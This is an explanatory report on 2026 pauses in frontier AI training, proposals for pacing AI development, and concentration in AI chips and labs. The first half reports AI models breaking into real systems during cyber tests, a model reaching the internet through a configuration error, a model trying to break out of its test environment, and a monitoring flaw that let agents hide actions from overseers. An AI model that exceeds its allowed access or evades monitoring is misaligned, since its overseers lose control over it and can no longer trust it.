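| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some work |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Eleven days at most |
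| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller experiments and product launches | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed account of its summer pause. The company first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately when each type of work could resume. Many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August but still held back some small experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

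OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. On 7 August it said the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, but it judged its new safeguards good enough and launched the model within days. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

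In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September.

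OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The gap in releases was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

Anthropic's summer pause followed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

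Anthropic then paused training in some of its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. By the end of August it had restarted most of this training, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that it gave no date for resuming them. Stopping these evaluations had the drawback of reducing outside scrutiny.

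Amodei announced the longest delay on 30 November, though no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights (its parameters), and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

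### Could anyone outside check?

Outsiders could verify very little. Each company decided for itself when to stop, which work was too risky and when to resume. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the dates of OpenAI's training pause come from OpenAI. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither group had verified the fixes as of 22 October.

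Outsiders can easily miss a pause in AI training, as Anthropic's summer pause shows. In mid-August, the company insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks, so the pause was probably under way when it made that claim.

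Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about the November delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. But it also cites decent evidence that the delay is real. In its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month.

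Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. These evaluators could compare a company's plans with what its computers are doing. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says the labs are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

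Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, committed the company to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, the company argued that if a single developer paused to add safety measures, others could carry on with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer would lose influence over how the technology develops.

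That month, Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But many people had understood it as a binding promise, and the change showed that voluntary promises offer little assurance once they become hard to keep.

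In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. The November delay goes further because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else. But it does not restore the old promise, because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

### Why a pause by one lab may change little

If one firm pauses, its rivals can keep going. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose first place during a six-week delay while the frontier moved almost as fast as before.

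A lab can also use the idle chips for other work. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If Anthropic's budget is similar, delaying a pretraining run leaves most of its research compute in use, and the company can use the chips reserved for the run to serve customers or test ideas for the next one. Some of those ideas may improve the delayed model.

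*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) tries to estimate how much delaying pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, a six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, postpones those capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

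Anthropic has another measure that could matter more. It says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each rule would delay two milestones if labs followed it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

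| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation. If better models help to build their successors, each wait also delays the next model's help, and the delays add up. The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that AI takes over much of AI research and that labs apply the rule to every small improvement. Applying it to every improvement would be hard to enforce when a company decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

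Contracts make long pauses expensive. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be about $47 billion a quarter, compared with revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

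OpenAI must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it is training a frontier model. GPT-6.2 has also sold less well than the company expected, so OpenAI has a strong reason to release a better model soon. It kept expanding during the summer pause. Its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, which discussed the pause, also announced that the company had joined the roughly 8-gigawatt data-centre project in Ohio.

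### Why a short pause can still help

Some dangers come from specific weaknesses that engineers can fix in weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pause. OpenAI had to stop again in September, so two weeks of repairs had not solved the problem.

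The new safeguards also slow research after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If the same overhead applied to all training compute, which normally grows 5x a year, OpenAI would fall about six weeks behind its old schedule. The true delay is smaller because only part of the compute needs monitoring, but routine monitoring could still delay OpenAI more than its two-week pause did.

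A pause can influence other companies too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which firms copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced them. That is good evidence that a safety measure can spread when it is easy to adopt, but a long pause would be much harder to copy. TheZvi points out that a company that stays ahead to set a good example encourages its rivals to go faster.

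Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, so we can't tell how investors valued the delay itself.

### The case for slowing down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) takes its name from an open letter from July. It defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Amodei does not want labs to halt training.

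Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. First, AI has begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast for safety research to keep up. Second, the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and the July attack did little economic harm.

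Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from that year's models. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* supports the claim that there is work to do, reporting that the company's pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

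Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, since a company is more likely to keep a promise to slow down if it can check that others are keeping theirs. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. For example, competitors that agree to delay their products could break competition law. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

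By November, Amodei wanted legislation that would go beyond voluntary pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. The government could block a model that reached a dangerous capability without matching improvements in safety. A law would solve part of the problem with pausing alone, because a lab that waited would no longer lose ground to American rivals.

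OpenAI made a different proposal on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on a ceiling for capabilities until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is a model's loss, or its error in predicting the next token. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

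A ceiling on this number would be easy to state but fairly easy to evade. Labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

Lifland thinks all this falls far short. Making the risk very small would, he thinks, take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that deal. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. Much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is, because a delay of a year or two would help a lot if researchers are close to a solution but much less if they are decades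 away.

### The case against, and what the White House Accord requires

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On this view, America would give up a lasting advantage if its companies slowed down and China's did not. Amodei takes the same danger seriously but thinks limits on chip exports and better protection against theft would preserve enough of America's lead to allow some delay.

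The Chinese reaction did not make a joint slowdown look likely either. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global AI governance. That criticism is easy to understand, since he is asking China to cooperate on safety while supporting export controls to limit its access to chips.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem, an industry-wide slowdown may only delay safe products. But this works only if every company notices the danger and is willing to wait.

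Jensen Huang, then head of NVIDIA, also opposed a slowdown. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in avoiding one, since it has already committed to buying $390 billion of components and capacity. His opposition is therefore weak evidence about the risks, though he may still be right.

Elon Musk said Amodei was right but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers but does much less to reduce the danger Amodei describes. A lab can still use the model to build a stronger one, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own tests.

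On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release models.

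### Would a slowdown show up in the data?

No public capability trend shows a slowdown so far. In November, METR reported continued rapid progress. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

But the public measures could not have detected pauses this short. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so if every lab had made no progress for six weeks, the score would have been only about 1.6 points lower than expected. That is smaller than the uncertainty in a single leading model's score. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either side.

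METR's time horizon is also too imprecise to detect the effect of a six-week stop. With a doubling time of four months, a complete stop of that length would leave the horizon about a fifth shorter than otherwise, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

A longer slowdown would become visible. If the frontier's progress halved to 7 points a year, the shortfall would exceed 3 points after just over five months. Even then, outsiders would find it hard to know whether the labs had chosen to slow down or had run short of chips, money or ideas. A company could also appear to slow down by withholding its best models while continuing its internal research at full speed.

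An evaluator could answer the question much sooner with records from inside the labs. Those records would need to include the planned and actual dates of training runs, the amount of compute going to each kind of research, and test scores for unreleased models. The date each lab starts using a new model in its own research would also help, since Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on it.

Evaluators would also have to work out what drives progress at each company. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, while Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. If both are right, a waiting period for new models would slow Anthropic considerably, while slowing OpenAI would require limits on how much compute it uses.

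## How concentrated are AI chips and labs, and does concentration speed progress?

A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and advanced memory, while ownership of AI compute is more evenly spread. There are also few frontier labs, but the leading ones have fairly similar amounts of compute. Concentration probably doesn't speed up AI progress overall, because NVIDIA earns far more than it spends on research, and close competition gives the labs a strong reason to keep improving. But the economic evidence is mixed, and the best study of a similar industry found slightly faster innovation with less competition.

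### How large are the leading firms' shares?

NVIDIA supplied 65.5% of the new AI computing power shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google's chips made up about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's 3%. The chart belongs to a sponsored series, but it covers the same five designers as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and uses the same unit, the H100-equivalent. This unit compares each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an NVIDIA H100. Most of Epoch's estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, so AMD and Amazon are too close to rank reliably.

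NVIDIA's share of spending is higher, because Google and Amazon get their own chips without paying NVIDIA's profit margin. Its share would be about 77% for that quarter, based on Epoch's price-performance figures and the assumption that AMD's and Huawei's chips cost as much per unit of performance as NVIDIA's. Its lead is larger still in published research, where Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that NVIDIA chips will account for 91% of the chip citations it tracks this year. Papers leave out most of what happens inside frontier labs, so this figure mainly reflects the habits of researchers who started out using CUDA.

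TSMC earned a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include chips for phones, cars and televisions, so they understate TSMC's importance to AI. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, which together designed 97% of the new computing power in Voronoi's count, all rely on TSMC.

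Market shares in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can change quickly. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter to 50% in the second, when Samsung had 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The research firm TrendForce said SK Hynix had trouble getting its HBM4 through a customer's tests. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, which would put Samsung ahead. Ordinary memory is a little less concentrated. The Chinese company CXMT had 9% of all third-quarter DRAM revenue, behind the same three firms, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

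Installed compute is the stock of chips that companies have accumulated over several years. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

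Frontier labs use much less computing power than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.00 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million at SpaceXAI. Together these labs use about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error, since DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so the labs' combined share will probably rise.

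### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 60% and four at 10% each scores 4,000, twice the score of five equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

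For the chips shipped in late 2025, the calculation is

65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,820

NVIDIA's share alone contributes almost 4,300 points. The table applies the same formula to the other layers. The ownership figure is a range because it is based only on Google's share, the hyperscalers' total, and the assumption that no other owner has more than 5%.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest firm | HHI |
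| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | New computing power, late 2025 | NVIDIA, 65.5% | 4,820 |
| Contract manufacturing | Revenue from all chips, spring 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | 5,350 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Revenue, spring 2026 | SK Hynix, 50% | 3,900 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Installed chips, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 1,150 to 1,850 |
| Frontier labs | Compute used by five labs, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 |

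The labs' score is close to 2,000, the lowest possible for five firms. Including DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers would lower it further.

The index also depends heavily on what counts as the market. In 2025, Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, where customers could rent but not buy them. Excluding those chips raises NVIDIA's share of the remaining computing power to 89% and the index to about 8,000. A company that wants to own its hardware therefore faces something close to a monopoly and has less choice than a lab willing to rent.

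### Do NVIDIA's profits pay for faster progress?

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power drive much of economic progress. Their profits pay for expensive research, and other firms take risks in the hope of similar profits. He thought most monopolies were temporary, because a new product would eventually destroy them.

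NVIDIA's early history fits this argument quite well. Profits from video-game graphics helped it develop CUDA for years before AI brought in much revenue. In a market with very thin margins, it might not have been able to keep investing for that long.

NVIDIA now earns far more profit than it spends on research. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but its revenue grew almost fivefold, so research fell from 27% of revenue to 10%. In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA reported $9.2 billion of operating expenses, which include sales and administration as well as research, and returned three times that amount to shareholders. Operating expenses were 8% of revenue, down from 10% a year earlier.

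If NVIDIA's margins fell, it could maintain its research budget by paying its shareholders less. AMD spent $6.5 billion on research in 2024, much less than NVIDIA but a quarter of its own revenue. Lower chip prices would threaten AMD's research well before NVIDIA's.

Schumpeter's point about the hope of profit is more convincing here. NVIDIA's gross margin of about 75% means a rival with a comparable chip could charge a third less and still earn a high margin. OpenAI, Broadcom, Google and Amazon are all investing in alternatives, and would have less reason to if NVIDIA sold its chips at close to cost.

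### When a monopolist has less to gain

Kenneth Arrow made the opposite case in 1962, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. When a monopolist introduces a better product, the new sales partly replace its old ones, so it gains less than a newcomer with no old sales to lose.

Suppose NVIDIA earns $60 billion a year from its current chip and could earn $100 billion from a better one. Developing the new chip is worth $40 billion a year to NVIDIA, but $100 billion to a newcomer that would take over the whole market. If the extra research costs $50 billion a year, only the newcomer will do it.

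The comparison changes if NVIDIA expects a rival to develop the chip anyway. Say the rival would then earn $50 billion and NVIDIA only $20 billion, because the two would compete on price. If NVIDIA develops the chip first, it keeps $100 billion instead of $20 billion, so the chip is worth $80 billion to NVIDIA and $50 billion to its rival. Gilbert and Newbery made this argument in 1982 to explain why monopolies can last. A monopolist that fears a rival has a strong incentive to innovate, but also to buy the rival's technology.

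NVIDIA seems to behave more like a company that fears its rivals. It has moved to yearly chip releases while its largest customers design their own processors. The AI boom also weakens Arrow's effect, because customers still want the old chips and new generations have mostly added to the stock of compute.

Arrow's argument better explains why Google launched a chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot could have reduced Google's large profits from search, while OpenAI had no search business to protect. Google may also have worried about false answers and its reputation, so fear of losing search revenue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

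### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile these arguments in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They compared competition with patents at 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994, counting a patent for more if later patents cited it often. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower when competition was weaker or stronger.

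Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. When two firms are equally advanced, competition keeps both firms' profits low, and either can earn much more by getting ahead, so more competition makes them innovate more. But if one firm is far behind, more competition reduces what it would earn after catching up, so it may stop trying. As competition increases, more industries have one firm far ahead of the others, and eventually further competition reduces innovation overall.

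The frontier labs are closely matched, so competition should push them to improve. A lab that falls behind can lose customers within months, and one with a clear lead can charge more. Too much competition could discourage them, though, because a lab would struggle to recover its costs if free models matched each new release within days. With open-weight models around half a year behind, investors are still willing to fund the next model.

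The prediction is less clear for chips, because AMD has been following a strong leader and a price war might push it out of the market before it catches up. We also can't use the British curve to place NVIDIA, because companies in that data typically had operating margins of a few per cent, while NVIDIA's was 67% in its latest quarter.

Some later studies did not find an inverted U. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American manufacturing. The most relevant study is Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), which covers processors for personal computers. It estimates that processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had faced no competition from AMD, although higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year.

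That result arises because processors last for years. A monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold, and people will replace those only if the new ones are much better. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. NVIDIA has a similar reason to keep improving its GPUs, though it is weaker during a shortage, when customers want new chips in addition to their old ones.

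Intel's later history suggests instead that competition speeds progress. Its mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores from early 2007 until 2017. AMD launched a competitive eight-core chip in March 2017, and Intel released a six-core one that October. Intel must have started work on it before AMD's launch, but it probably expected the competition. Even if the 2011 estimate is right, a 4% effect is tiny compared with the growth in training compute of 5x a year.

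### Why there may be room for only a few labs

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers of large AI models, but also strong forces that could leave only a few in the market.

Developing a frontier model costs a lot, while serving one more user costs little. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on development and $5 a year per user on running the model. Its total cost in the first year is $15 per user if it has a billion users, but $105 if it has 100 million. The larger lab can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either helps it grow.

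The same model can also write code, answer legal questions and operate a computer, so its developer can enter many markets without building a new model for each. Data from users helps a lab find its model's mistakes. Chips, specialised staff and good data are scarce, which makes it harder for newcomers to start. Korinek and Vipra worry that these advantages could eventually let a single firm dominate the market, as Google came to dominate internet search.

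AI that helps with AI research could strengthen this effect, because the lab with the best model would also have the best research assistant. That lab might then stay ahead even if its rivals had as many chips.

No single lab has come to dominate the market so far. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, yet Anthropic caught up in capability and, if press reports are right, nearly in revenue. Researchers move between labs and take ideas with them, and customers can switch models by changing a few lines of code. But competing at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Korinek and Vipra's argument is therefore better at explaining why few new labs can reach the frontier than at predicting which existing lab will win.

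### What cloud companies get from investing in labs

A vertical tie is a link between firms at different stages of production, such as a cloud company and the lab that rents its machines. Such ties can speed up AI development by giving a young lab money and compute. They can also let the larger firm favour its partner or keep it away from competitors.

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had ordered all five companies involved to provide information, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in the two labs. In return they received shares or rights to future shares, some of the labs' revenue, and various rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to limit the labs' dealings with others. The contracts also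 required the labs to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

FTC staff saw three possible risks to competition. Other developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers, the labs might find it expensive to change cloud providers, and the investors could learn sensitive technical and commercial information that their competitors would not have. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

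The labs have since become less dependent on a single partner. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025 but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic's came from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Even SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

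These arrangements can give a company a stake in its rival's success. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and earns money when Anthropic rents more of its TPUs. Google could slow Anthropic by refusing it chips, but it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its stake. Anthropic would probably have grown more slowly without Google's and Amazon's money and chips. The danger to a lab would be greater if its investors agreed to stop supplying it, or if a shortage forced Google to choose between supplying Anthropic and supplying its own researchers.

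### NVIDIA's deals with Groq and Hugging Face

Groq was a start-up whose chips for running AI models keep data in fast on-chip memory, so they don't need HBM. In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and many of its engineers, while Groq remained a separate company. The deal was worth $17 billion, according to *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026). Investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion in September 2025.

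Kitson, citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department is examining whether NVIDIA and Groq chose a licence to avoid antitrust rules. An ordinary takeover of this size would have required them to notify the authorities and wait for a review. The high price fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a monopolist will pay a lot to avoid competition. It also fits the simpler explanation that NVIDIA could sell the technology to far more customers than Groq could.

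This deal would barely have changed the HHI. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, and US guidelines presume harm in a highly concentrated market if the increase is more than 100 points. With NVIDIA at 65.5%, the other firm would need about 0.8% of the market to reach that threshold. A start-up with a promising design but few sales falls well below it, even if it might have become a serious rival.

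In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts millions of open models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

Hugging Face doesn't make chips, so buying it would not increase NVIDIA's market share. But NVIDIA could make models on the site work best with its own GPUs, add support for AMD's chips late, or use download data to see which rival products are becoming popular. Even small obstacles to using other chips could matter because most developers use whatever works first. Jensen Huang promised to keep the site open to all chips and clouds. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since many developers would leave if Hugging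 Face stopped supporting other hardware.

### What are competition authorities investigating?

The US Justice Department began a broad examination of NVIDIA under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. In October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had asked about NVIDIA's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and about possible pressure on customers (NDTV, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The inquiry also covers NVIDIA's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers.

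The most serious question for AI development is whether NVIDIA offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. During a shortage, such an offer can be more persuasive than a discount. A customer that needs GPUs might buy NVIDIA's networking equipment instead of a competitor's, even if the competitor's is better. The sources said only that officials had explored the question, and there is no public finding that NVIDIA made such offers.

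On 12 November, hours after Huang resigned, Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on NVIDIA, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Semafor did not say what the investigation covers, and it may be the same one Reuters had already described. Neither outlet reported that the Justice Department had decided to sue.

The European Commission approved NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai without conditions in December 2024, concluding that customers would still have other software to choose from. In its own inquiry, the French competition authority searched NVIDIA's offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges.

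China's case concerns NVIDIA's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. China approved the purchase on condition that NVIDIA kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and did not force them to buy its products together. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken China's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

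The Mellanox approval has also caused trouble for NVIDIA in Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, said that to win China's approval, NVIDIA had agreed not to move important technology to the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

None of these inquiries is likely to affect the pace of AI soon. American antitrust investigations often take years, while NVIDIA releases new chips every year. By the time a court ordered a change in how NVIDIA sells Rubin, its customers would probably be buying a newer chip. Companies may still behave more cautiously while officials are watching. The Justice Department could affect the Hugging Face deal sooner, because it can challenge the deal before it closes.

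### Are rivals weakening NVIDIA's position?

After earlier reports of the American inquiry, NVIDIA said that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever works best for them. It declined to comment on the October report. Its results in public speed tests support its claim to win on merit, and the growing use of other chips supports its claim that customers have a choice.

Google is the clearest example of successful entry into the AI chip market, with more than a fifth of the new computing power shipped in late 2025. AMD has said that it can make technically superior hardware, but its contracts with OpenAI and Meta are mostly for future deliveries, and it accounted for only about 5% of new computing power at the end of 2025.

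Custom chips were not clearly taking share from NVIDIA by then either. TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the installed stock, about the same as their share of new shipments, so Google had mostly kept pace with a fast-growing market. This comparison is rough, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang was worried about NVIDIA's purchase commitments, so the company seems to have expected more competition.

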